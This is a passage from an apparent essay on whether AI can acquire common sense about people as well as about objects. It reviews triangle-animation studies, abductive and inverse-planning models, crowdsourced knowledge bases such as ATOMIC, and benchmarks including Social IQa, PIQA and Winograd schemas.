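A program can cover more of the long tail with general rules than with separate facts, but somebody has to decide how general to make them. Davis and Marcus give the example of sticking a pin into a carrot, which makes a hole in the carrot and not in the pin. A rule about pushing sharp objects into other objects is more useful than a fact about pins and carrots, but it is not obvious what the rule should cover. Nails in wood, staples in paper and a spade in the ground all seem to belong. It is less clear whether to include a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, since a finger is not sharp, or a pin put into water, since the hole fills immediately. In 2015 nobody had a general way of choosing how broad a rule should be.

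The same questions apply to Mary, who avoided mentioning her father to John because John had lost his. A rule about fathers and bereaved sons is too narrow, since it could be widened to cover mothers, brothers, a divorce, a dog or a job. "Avoid anything that might make someone sad" is too wide, since friends would have little left to talk about. The rule also has an exception, like the pin in water. Everyone talks about John's father at his funeral, and John would be hurt if they didn't.

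This obstacle seems somewhat greater for common sense about people than for common sense about objects. Exceptions to the rule about holes depend mostly on what things are made of, and anyone can test a doubtful case with a pin. The rule about grief has exceptions that depend on the person, the occasion and the culture, and these are harder to test because doing so may end a friendship.

Using stored examples instead of rules does not avoid the problem because, as Davis and Marcus point out, the programmer must then decide which features make two examples similar. A neural network learns such features during training, but it may learn the wrong ones.

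Recent evidence suggests that models can find a suitable level of description in an unfamiliar setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than people on 96 per cent of its levels, according to the test's organisers, whose results Marcus reproduces. In one environment, Astra wrote itself compact notes on the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts, and matched each operation to a control. It had therefore worked out which details mattered and ignored the rest. Marcus says the key question is how robust this ability is. The environments also respond to every move, which makes it easy to discover that a description is wrong, whereas John may never tell Mary that she said too much.

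### Why a little common sense earned little

Davis and Marcus add a practical reason for the slow progress. Isolated facts are easy to collect, but because of the long tail each is seldom needed, so a program with a little common sense may be hardly more useful than one with none. A complete reasoner would be very valuable, especially in a robot, but its builders might have to finish much of the work before they saw any benefit, and software companies prefer projects that bring benefits at every stage.

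Suppose a household robot faces 50 situations a day that need common sense. If it handles each correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get through a whole day without a mistake about once in 200 days (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). At 99 per cent, it will do so about six days in ten (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), but a single mistake, such as sweeping up the cat, can still be serious.

Language models have largely removed this obstacle for conversation. People pay for help with writing and programming, and the training that provides it also improves the models' common sense. Tenenbaum describes the resulting commercial investment as unprecedented. Partial common sense is useful in a chatbot because the reader can ignore a foolish answer. The obstacle is still greater for physical tasks, because a household robot's mistakes are harder to undo. It also remains for agents that deal with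 people unsupervised, because an insulting message is hard to take back.

### Marcus and his critics in 2026

In their 2025 essay, Davis and Marcus concluded that many of the problems they had raised ten years earlier remained unsolved. They thought general-purpose AI would mature only when researchers worked directly on reasoning about things that interact in space and persist in time. That December, Marcus told Marketplace (2025) that world models were the key to AGI. He and Belle argue that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient.

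Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was building them. The 2020 claim treats formal logic and neural networks as separate methods that each fail on common sense about people. A network that writes its own symbolic descriptions uses both, so evidence about either method alone no longer settles what AI can do.

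Marcus still doubts that recent successes will carry over to everyday life. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results. Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI or only a clever use of a field in which a program can check the answers. OpenAI had not published enough for anyone to tell. He developed the argument in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result amazing. But it relied on Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Marcus sees no equivalent of either in medicine,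 business or robotics.

Others expect much more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his 2026 post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocking the old dismissal of language models as machines that merely recombine text. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who formerly worked at OpenAI, took the other side of Marcus's bet about films and novels, at odds of 10 to 1. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test.

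Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about how far the methods will spread, but both make testing central, and some everyday predictions are easier to test than others. A robot can test a prediction about a falling vase by dropping one, and a simulator can repeat the fall a million times. Nobody can repeat the horse's head threat on that scale, and if one producer gives in, it may be because he has changed his mind about the singer, not because of the threat. Training that depends on automatic checking should therefore help more with predictions about falling vases than with predictions about threats.

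## Moving triangles: inferring intentions from motion

People see threats in scenes far simpler than the one in Woltz's bedroom. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, of cardboard shapes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The triangles bump into each other several times while the disc goes into the rectangle. The large triangle goes in too, shuts the door and repeatedly moves towards the disc, which darts from corner to corner. Then the small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and the two of them close it with the large triangle inside. The large triangle eventually gets out and goes twice round the rectangle behind the other two, which then leave the screen. Finally, the large triangle breaks the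 rectangle's walls.

The first 34 students only had to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people, though two students saw birds. The remaining student used geometric terms almost throughout but called the large triangle "he" near the end. A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went inside to hide or to get away from the fight. They agreed less about why the fight happened. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, while one student saw an angry mother whose children had come home late.

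Heider and Simmel traced these impressions to details of the motion. Viewers saw the large triangle hit the small one when it moved up to it quickly and stopped on contact, and the small one immediately moved off in the same direction. They saw the shapes push the door, never the reverse, because the door moved only when a shape was touching it. Motion without contact was more ambiguous. Running behind another animal can be chasing, as when a dog runs behind a rabbit, or following, as when a small rabbit runs behind a big one.

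The motives viewers attributed to the shapes depended on the surrounding events. The disc enters the rectangle during the fight, so most viewers who gave a reason said it was hiding. The large triangle enters just before it corners the disc, so they said it was chasing the disc. A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards. Nearly all still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one reversed scene, the small triangle and the disc moved behind the large triangle. Four viewers saw the pair chasing the large triangle, and five saw it leading them, for example to show them a house it wanted to rent out.

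### Fourteen hundred axioms about minds

The computer scientists Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, of the University of Southern California, tried to write down the knowledge such viewers use. In *Formalizations of Commonsense Psychology* (2004), they found it surprising that formal theories of people had barely gone beyond simple notions of belief and intention, when researchers had made so much progress on physical topics such as heat.

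They began by finding out what a theory would have to cover. Gordon collected 372 strategies that people use in ten fields, including politics, personal relationships and artistic performance, and reduced them to a vocabulary of about 1,000 terms, two-thirds of which were concepts from everyday psychology. According to *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans* (Dawson, 2017), the work took fifteen years and produced 1,400 axioms. The axioms form 29 theories of psychology, on subjects such as memory, planning, emotion and the causes of failure, and 16 background theories, on subjects such as time and causality. They cover much more than the logic used for the muddy children, which deals only with knowledge.

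The axioms describe folk psychology. Hobbs (2023) explains that they are meant to capture the inferences people make about goals, whatever the real mechanisms in their heads, so an axiom can be useful even if psychologists would reject it. Getting enough axioms is a bigger difficulty. Hobbs told Dawson that a computer would need about ten million to imitate human intelligence, and hoped that it could learn most of them once people had carefully written the first 10,000. The two people who wrote the first 1,400 would need about a century to write 10,000 at the same pace.

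### Explaining a chase by abduction

In 2015, Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon published Triangle-COPA, a test for theories of this kind, with 100 questions about the characters in the 1944 film. Each question describes a few events, in English and in logic, and offers two explanations. The right answer is the one that all the human raters chose, and guessing would get about half the questions right.

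In question 83, a small triangle and a big triangle are side by side when a passing circle pushes the small one. The big triangle then chases the circle. Is the big triangle angry about the push, or is it the circle's friend and wants to say hello?

Deduction would start from a cause. If angry people chase those they are angry with, and the triangle is angry with the circle, then it will chase the circle. The question requires reasoning back from the chase to the anger. This is abduction, which looks for assumptions that would explain an observation. Its conclusions are uncertain because the triangle might be playing tag, so a program has to compare explanations. In an earlier method that Hobbs helped to devise, each assumption has a penalty, and the program looks for the set that implies all the observations and has the lowest total penalty.

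In 2016, Gordon, in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, replaced the costs with probabilities, so the cheapest explanation became the most probable one. Each rule has an extra condition that stands for everything else that must be right for the rule to hold, much like McCarthy's condition that nothing prevents an action. The number attached to this condition is the probability that the rule works in a given case. Question 83 uses these rules:

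- Someone who wants to attack another will approach them (0.3) and push them (0.1).
- Someone who is angry with another will chase them (0.2).
- Someone who likes the victim of an attack will be angry with the attacker (0.9).

The program works backwards from the three events. The approach and the push both follow if the circle wants to attack the small triangle. The chase follows if the big triangle is angry with the circle, and the anger follows if the circle has attacked someone the big triangle likes. That someone could be the small triangle, so a single attack helps to explain all three events. The program still has to assume that the circle has this goal (0.5), that the attack happens (0.1) and that the big triangle likes the small one (0.2). Treating all these as independent, it multiplies them:

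0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.000054

This probability is tiny, but every other explanation the program found was even less probable. The explanation includes the big triangle's anger, so the program chooses that answer.

Like Heider and Simmel's viewers, the program interprets a movement by what happens around it. It explains the chase by anger and liking only because it has already assumed the attack to explain the push. With the attack assumed, this explanation contributes a factor of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, which is higher than the probability of 0.01 for a chase that just happens. Given only the chase, the program would have to assume the attack as well. That would reduce the factor to 0.0036, and the program would leave the chase unexplained.

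The program answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. In 56 of them, the most probable explanation included the right answer. In the others, the right answer was only in a lower-ranked explanation, but still a more probable one than the wrong answer's. Gordon wrote 136 rules by hand for these questions, along with 116 statements of how common each kind of event or state is, and set the probabilities by intuition. The score therefore shows that logic can express this much social common sense and that a program can use it, but not how the program would do on questions Gordon had not seen.

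The nine failures are more informative. Seven involved feelings that result from the events. In one, a big triangle pulls a small triangle away from a circle it is hugging, and the question is how the two feel. It is easy to write a rule that such a separation causes unhappiness, but abduction infers the causes of what has happened, and in this story the unhappiness causes nothing. Two questions, one of which also asked about feelings, depended on something that did not happen, such as a triangle hesitating to open a door. The logical description ended when the triangle reached the door, so it contained no hesitation to explain. In the last failure, a big triangle and a circle each kiss a small triangle, wave and leave, and the answer is that they are its parents. The description had eleven parts, many of them alike, and the program could not search all the ways of combining them even in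 hours.

A later version of the program interpreted the whole 1944 film, using 81 axioms to explain 76 actions, and its account roughly matched what most viewers had reported. Gordon acknowledged in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative* (2025) that the same axioms would not give a humanlike interpretation of any other film.

In both cases the program started with statements such as "the circle pushes the small triangle". A person had already watched the shapes and decided that a pattern of contact was a push. Gordon deliberately left this step out to concentrate on the reasoning, and notes that the rules contain very little about space, time or physics. The program could reason about people without physical common sense because a person had already interpreted the physical events for it.

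### Inferring a goal by inverse planning

The second approach starts from the movements. A planner takes a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning takes what somebody did and works out the goal, by asking how likely a sensible agent would be to do this for each goal it might have. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the formula, an application of Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

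P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term is the probability of the action if the agent has the goal. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has acted. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every goal and divide each by the total.

The middle term needs a theory of what sensible agents do. In a common version, which *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses, the faster an action leads to the goal, the more likely the agent is to take it, though agents sometimes choose worse actions. One way to write this is to make each action's probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how rational the agent is.

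Suppose we know that a small triangle is moving a ball to the left-hand corner. A big triangle comes up to the ball. It can push the ball left, leave it alone or push it right. If it wants to help, these actions have values of 1, 0 and −1, and if it wants to hinder, the values are reversed. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Big triangle's action | If helping | If hindering |
|---|---|---|
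| Pushes the ball left | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Leaves it alone | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Pushes the ball right | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The big triangle pushes the ball left. If we thought helping and hindering were equally likely before the push, we get 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.335 for helping and 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 for hindering. Dividing 0.335 by the total gives helping a probability of 0.88. Someone who had just seen the big triangle bully the small one might start with a prior of only 0.2 for helping. The same push would raise it to 0.65, and a second push to the left would raise it to 0.93. If β were 0, the big triangle would be acting at random and we could learn nothing about its intentions from its pushes.

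People do not always reason like this. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) found that the standard model matched people's judgments less well as the task became more complex. A version that included a bias about how predictable a plan is did not show this decline.

### When one goal depends on another

Helping is an unusual kind of goal because it refers to somebody else's. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, represent this by letting one agent's reward depend on the other's success:

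reward = (1 − |α|) × (success at own goal) + α × (success at the other's goal) − effort

The agent helps when α is 1, hinders when α is −1, and pursues a goal of its own when α is 0.

In the example we knew where the small triangle wanted the ball. If we don't, a push to the left is a help if the small triangle is aiming for the left-hand corner and a hindrance if it is aiming for the right. The big triangle's push then tells us nothing by itself, and we have to interpret the small triangle's behaviour too. Suppose that it also pushes left, that the same probabilities apply, and that both corners are equally likely at the start. There are now four combinations to compare:

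- aiming left, and the big triangle is helping: 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.449
- aiming left, and the big triangle is hindering: 0.67 × 0.09 = 0.060
- aiming right, and the big triangle is helping: 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008
- aiming right, and the big triangle is hindering: 0.09 × 0.67 = 0.060

The two combinations that include helping account for 0.457 of the total 0.577, so the probability of helping is 0.79, down from 0.88 when we knew the small triangle's goal.

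If each agent has 36 possible goals instead of two, the number of combinations rises from four to 1,296. If each agent may also have any of four strengths, there are 20,736 combinations, and for each one a program must work out what both agents would do. The problem is harder still if the big triangle doesn't know what the small one wants, because its actions then depend on its beliefs about the small triangle, which may depend on the small triangle's beliefs about it, and so on. Netanyahu and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the agents know each other's goals, partly to keep the computation manageable.

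### PHASE and SIMPLE

PHASE is their set of 500 computer-generated animations in the style of the 1944 film, each lasting 10 to 25 seconds. Two agents move among walls, coloured landmarks and up to two objects. The agents differ in size and strength, and neither can see everything. A planning program chooses each agent's actions, and a physics engine, of the kind used in computer games, calculates what happens when things push or collide. In one animation, a large agent cannot get past a barrier, so a smaller one brings an object round to the large one, and they carry the object to a landmark together.

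In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) used PHASE to compare people with a program called SIMPLE and several alternatives. Josh Tenenbaum, who wants to build AI on theories of how children think, co-authored both studies.

SIMPLE performs inverse planning with a physics engine inside it. Each of its hypotheses specifies both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths. It makes 15 initial guesses, largely from where things end up and what they have moved towards. It then simulates the animation that each guess would produce and compares it with the real one. The probability of the observed movements under a hypothesis is

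e^(−0.05 × D)

where D is the distance between the simulated and real positions, added up over the whole animation. A guess with D = 20 gets 0.37 and a guess with D = 60 gets 0.05. SIMPLE favours stretches where a simulation went most wrong, makes a new guess from what happened there, and decides whether to keep it. After six rounds, it adds up the weights of the hypotheses that share a goal. It has then tried on the order of a hundred hypotheses instead of 20,736.

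Two hundred people judged 100 animations also used to test SIMPLE and the other programs. They chose each agent's goal from a list and said whether the agents' relationship was friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average, they got 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relationships right. The 2021 study had reported 97 and 99 per cent, but those figures were for the most common answer in a group, which can be right even when many members are wrong.

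SIMPLE was the most accurate program on both questions. Its accuracy differed significantly from people's in only one of the four types of scene for goals, and in none for relationships. Ying and colleagues also checked whether its uncertainty matched disagreement among people. The correlation between its probabilities and the shares of people choosing each answer was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while no alternative reached 0.6. The answers of two random halves of the human group correlated more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.96, so SIMPLE does not fully account for people's judgments.

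Neural networks did much worse. In the 2021 tests, two networks trained on PHASE identified 40.5 and 48.5 per cent of the goals, against 87 per cent for SIMPLE. The 2026 study used SocialGNN, a network trained on the animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google that several newer generations have since replaced. Both had particular trouble when the agents wanted the same object in different places. In such scenes the agents often hold the object and pull in opposite directions, while it moves along with them. SocialGNN mistook this for carrying the object together and classified none of these relationships correctly. SIMPLE got 91 per cent of them right, because two agents with the same destination would not move so jerkily. But it identified only 59 per cent of the goals in these scenes, against 76 per cent for people. It often judged that an agent was only obstructing the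 other when that agent wanted the object for itself.

### Physics inside the social judgment

Ying and colleagues also tested a version of inverse planning without the physics. It recorded only facts such as whether an agent was touching an object or was close to a landmark. It was good at recognising when two agents were acting independently, which needs little physics if one heads for the red circle and the other for the blue. But it identified only 35 per cent of the goals in these scenes. An agent that stays beside an object without moving it may be guarding it or may be too weak to push it, and a program that ignores force cannot distinguish these cases.

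This is good evidence that some social judgments depend on physical ones, though the comparison has weaknesses. The program without physics also had a coarser description of where everything was, which may explain some of its mistakes. SIMPLE also had an unusual advantage. Its simulator is the same kind as the one that produced the animations, so its model of how the agents plan and how things move was already correct. A program's model of real people might not be, and inferring their intentions also depends on their faces, speech and history, as well as their physical actions.

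Even so, the results raise doubts about the 2020 claim that neural networks can model common sense about physical action but not about human interaction. A network that confuses a tug-of-war with teamwork may have misjudged the forces before inferring any motives. Ying and colleagues suggest that weak physical common sense partly explains Gemini's results. There is evidence that people also rely on physical understanding to infer motives. Ying and colleagues cite experiments in which ten-month-old infants judged how much an agent wanted something by how much effort it made to get it.

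SIMPLE also combines logic with a neural network instead of relying on only one of them. It searches for plans using symbolic statements such as "the object is on the landmark", estimates each agent's strength with a small neural network, and leaves collisions to the physics engine. Its main weakness is that it is slow. People see at a glance who is helping whom, but SIMPLE has to run many simulations and plan for two agents in each. Ying and colleagues hope to train a network to give SIMPLE's answers directly. If that works, a neural network will model this small part of social common sense, but it will have learned to do so from a program with an explicit theory of agents and physics.

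### Mockery in sixteen still frames

A test of more recent models gives the 2020 claim some support. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used twelve short clips of triangles that psychologists had developed to study how people attribute mental states. In some, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one only chases or follows the other, or both drift at random. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, described each clip in their own words, and three other language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles.

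On the clips showing persuasion, mockery and deceit, the nine models averaged 2.3, and all nine scored below the 4.3 that typical adults had averaged in an earlier study. The models came much closer to typical adults on the clips showing simple chasing and following. They seem to recognise chasing better than mockery, which is roughly what Gavrilenko and Morozova would have predicted.

The models saw each clip as a single picture with sixteen frames in a grid, not as a moving image, and human raters had scored the adults' descriptions, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, the models' average scores hardly changed. In Heider and Simmel's film, reversing the order makes the small triangle hit the large one, so a viewer who ignores the order cannot tell the attacker from the victim. Numbering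 the frames helped some models. Five of the nine then attributed the most intention to the scenes of mockery and deceit, less to the chases and least to the random drifting, which none did without the numbers.

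## Crowdsourced social knowledge and question sets about objects and people

Gordon wrote the rules for his triangle questions by hand. Other researchers wanted far more social knowledge than a few experts could write down, so they paid people on the internet to supply it in ordinary English and trained neural networks on the results. They also crowdsourced many of the questions they used to test the networks.

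### PersonX yells at PersonY

Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018), in *Event2Mind*, took about 25,000 short descriptions of events from stories, blogs and lists of idioms. They replaced the people in them with placeholders, so that one description covers anyone who does the same thing. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then wrote why PersonX would do it and how PersonX and anyone else would feel afterwards. For "PersonX starts to yell at PersonY", the answers were:

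- PersonX's intent: to express anger, to vent their frustration, to get PersonY's full attention
- PersonX's reaction: mad, frustrated, annoyed
- Others' reactions: shocked, humiliated, mad at PersonX

The collection does not cover what happens next. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) added this and several other kinds of inference, for a total of 877,000 entries about 24,000 events. An effect of the yelling, for example, might be that PersonY bursts into tears. In one of the paper's own examples, PersonX compliments PersonY. PersonX wanted to be nice, will feel good and want to chat, and comes across as caring. PersonY will feel flattered, smile, and want to return the compliment. ATOMIC classifies the smile as an effect, because people do not decide to smile, and returning the compliment as something PersonY wants.

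Another of ATOMIC's nine relations covers what PersonX must do before an event. For example, PersonX needs to put coffee in the filter before making PersonY's coffee, so even a collection about people contains some physical common sense. When other workers checked a sample of the entries, they accepted 86 per cent.

### A network that writes new entries

Even 24,000 events are only a small part of the long tail. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, therefore trained a language model to write entries about events it had not seen. Each entry has three parts, such as "take a nap", "causes" and "have energy". The model receives the first two and has to produce the third, one word at a time. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss:

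loss = −Σ log P(next word | all the words before it)

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.4 and then "energy" a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.92 + 2.30 = 3.22. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.20.

Bosselut and colleagues started with OpenAI's first GPT model, which had already learned to predict the text of a large collection of books. When the model generated ten answers to each prompt, raters accepted 56 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for the same network without that earlier training. When the model used the most probable word at each step, they accepted 77.5 per cent, not far below the 86 per cent for entries that people had written.

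The model had more trouble with how an action affects other people than with the person who acts, called PersonX. Raters accepted 81 per cent of its answers about PersonX and 70 per cent of those about others (averages of the paper's figures for the separate relations). The gap was smaller for entries written by people, of which raters accepted 87 and 85 per cent respectively.

### People, objects and events in one collection

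*(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) extended ATOMIC to objects and sequences of events. The new edition has 1.33 million entries. Nine of its relations are social, seven are physical (bread is made of dough and can be used to make French toast) and seven connect events (an allergy to cats may prevent someone from adopting one). Some of the physical entries came from ConceptNet, the volunteer-built collection that Davis and Marcus had criticised.

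Hwang and colleagues report the share of sampled entries that workers accepted for each relation. The unweighted averages are 88 per cent for the social relations, 90 per cent for the physical ones and 96 per cent for those between events. The small gap between people and objects depends on how the relations are grouped and weighted. The physical group includes what people and animals generally want, such as doctors wanting to cure patients, and these entries scored highest. Without them, the physical average is also 88 per cent. If each relation is weighted by its number of entries, the social group leads by 87 per cent to 84. This is mainly because most physical entries are about the uses of objects, and workers had deliberately supplied some odd ones, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat.

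So people could write down common sense about each other roughly as accurately as common sense about objects. The entries differed more in how often workers judged them to be true. Workers rated most acceptable social entries as sometimes or likely true, while the physical ones leaned slightly towards always or often true.

Hwang and colleagues also compared how well language models produced such entries before and after training on a collection. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters accepted. ATOMIC here means the original edition, which is about people. The part of ConceptNet they used is mostly about objects and categories.

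| Model | ATOMIC | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no training on the collection | 38 | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the collection | 64 | 75 |
| BART, trained on the collection | 83 | 76 |

Without such training, GPT-2 XL was clearly worse on people than on objects. But BART, a smaller network that had learned to repair damaged text, did better on people once it had been trained on examples. In 2019 COMET had scored higher on objects, with 91.7 per cent for ConceptNet and 77.5 per cent for ATOMIC. Because the results vary so much, it is hard to argue that neural networks are inherently worse at social knowledge. Hwang and colleagues add that a model without this training may score low even if it has learned the facts from text, because it may be unable to express them when prompted. In that case, the training mostly teaches it how to answer.

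Obstacles to a plan are the most striking example. Raters found 1.3 per cent of the untrained GPT-2 XL's suggestions plausible, compared with 85 per cent of BART's after training. For PersonX accepting PersonY's apology, BART generated the obstacle that PersonX is too angry. McCarthy's condition that nothing prevents an action requires somebody to list what might prevent it, and a network can now generate candidates for cases nobody has listed. But its training does not establish whether Ben in particular is too angry to forgive Ann.

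### Choi's case for language over logic

The computer scientist Yejin Choi, who co-wrote all four of these papers, thinks researchers should represent common sense in ordinary language rather than logic. Her essay *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022) begins with the psychologist Roger Shepard's drawing of two monsters in a tunnel. We immediately see one chasing the other, and the pursuer looks hostile and the other afraid, although their faces are identical. If somebody told us they were practising a dance, we would change our minds.

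Choi first argues that in everyday reasoning people look for plausible explanations that may turn out to be wrong, whereas logic produces conclusions that must be true. This is a fair objection to deduction, but logicians had already developed default rules and circumscription, which allow conclusions to be withdrawn. Gordon's program also used logical rules to infer the anger behind a chase.

The argument from scale is stronger. People can combine concepts without limit, but logic usually relies on "some oracle" to supply the concepts and rules. No such oracle exists, and adding probabilities to a small set of rules does not enlarge it. Gordon's rules illustrate the problem of scale because they were written for one set of questions about triangles. Any special notation will also leave out some of what a sentence can express, while people learn most of what they know through language, despite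 its ambiguities.

Choi illustrates the alternative with a man called Gary who stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, a case Marcus had used to criticise language models. ATOMIC has no entry about stacking kindling, but COMET inferred that Gary wanted to start a fire and had probably needed to get a lighter first. COMET generates a likely answer directly, so it does not have to consider every possible answer and reject the bad ones.

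Knowledge expressed in ordinary language is harder to check for consistency than knowledge expressed in logic. A logical formula has definite consequences, so a program can check whether two formulas contradict each other, but nothing prevents COMET from generating that PersonY is grateful in one entry and furious in the next. Choi lists consistency among the unsolved problems. Her argument concerns common sense as a whole, from naive physics to folk psychology, so it gives no reason to expect logic to succeed with objects and fail with people.

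### Social IQa and PIQA

In 2019, two teams that both included Choi published large tests, one about people and one about physical tasks. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), the test about people, started from events in ATOMIC. Workers turned each event into a short situation with named people, wrote a question about it and supplied right and wrong answers. In one item, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator, and the question is why. The correct answer is to squeeze into the elevator, and the wrong ones are to get very close to Austin and to flirt with him.

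Style often reveals which answers are wrong, so the team took some wrong answers from the correct answers to other questions about the same situation. If the question is what Alex will want to do after spilling food on the floor, a wrong answer may be something Alex needed to do beforehand. Such an answer sounds natural and fits the situation, but some clues remained. The neural network BERT-large still chose correctly 45.5 per cent of the time when shown only the three answers, without the situation or the question, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

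The questions in *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) were inspired by Instructables, a website where people explain how to make and repair things. Workers looked at a page, then wrote a goal, a way of achieving it and a subtly wrong alternative. One question is about whether to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net or a solid seal to find something lost on a carpet. The net lets air through and catches the object, while the seal stops the suction. In about 60 per cent of the questions, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. Bisk and colleagues used BERT-large to find and remove questions that a program could answer from their style.

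| | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 38,000 | about 21,000 |
| Choices per question | 3 | 2 |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% |
| People | 84.4% | 94.9% |
| Best model at release | 64.5% (BERT-large) | 77.1% (RoBERTa) |
| OpenAI's first GPT | 63.0% | 69.2% |

The scores are not directly comparable, because guessing earns more on PIQA and people also do better on it. One adjustment is to ask how far a model had got from guessing towards the human score. For Social IQa, this is

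(64.5 − 33.3) / (84.4 − 33.3) = 0.61

and for PIQA it is

(77.1 − 50) / (94.9 − 50) = 0.60

So just before Gavrilenko and Morozova made their claim in 2020, the best networks had covered about three-fifths of the distance on both tests, though a different network led on each. OpenAI's first GPT was run on both, and it covered 58 per cent of the distance on people but only 43 per cent on physical tasks. This is the opposite of what their claim implies, but it is weak evidence, since the gap also depends on how tricky the writers made the questions.

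These scores are out of date. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because most of the questions have been publicly available since 2019 and recent models may have trained on them. *Global PIQA* (2025), a newer test in the same format, is a better measure of current models' everyday knowledge, mostly about objects. In early 2026, the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged over 90 per cent on it across more than a hundred languages.

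### The trophy and the demonstrators

An older test mixed the two kinds of common sense. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun whose meaning depends on the difference. His best-known example is physical: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The pairs are called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included the social example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators.

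The test presents one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for example, will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so on average it does no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve from words that often occur together. A sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is too easy, because "racing car" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

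*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs at a 2016 competition got 58 per cent on a set of pronoun problems similar to Winograd schemas. Most of the others relied on knowledge their builders had added for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, and that November another reached 90.1 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

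The successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar sentences. Such a model can replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and choose the version to which it assigns the higher probability, so it needs no handwritten rules about suitcases or city councils. The largest set of training sentences, WinoGrande, had nearly 44,000 examples (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019, *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*).

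Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and several of the test's creators, concluded that solving the schemas does not show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the test would produce clever tricks for one narrow problem. Some items also failed Levesque's conditions. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer "the roof" because people repair roofs more often than trees. About 14 per cent of the 273 sentences had this fault. These are too few to explain a score of 90 per cent, but other researchers found that the models' performance dropped significantly when they also tightened the scoring and changed the training.

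The overall scores combine questions about objects, such as the trophy, with questions about people, such as the demonstrators, so they don't show which kind of common sense was harder. They show that by late 2019 neural networks could answer many questions of both kinds. The trophy question is also no simpler to analyze in logic than the demonstrator question, since Davis needed a fairly complex theory to state what "too large" means when one thing has to fit inside another.

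### What writers leave out

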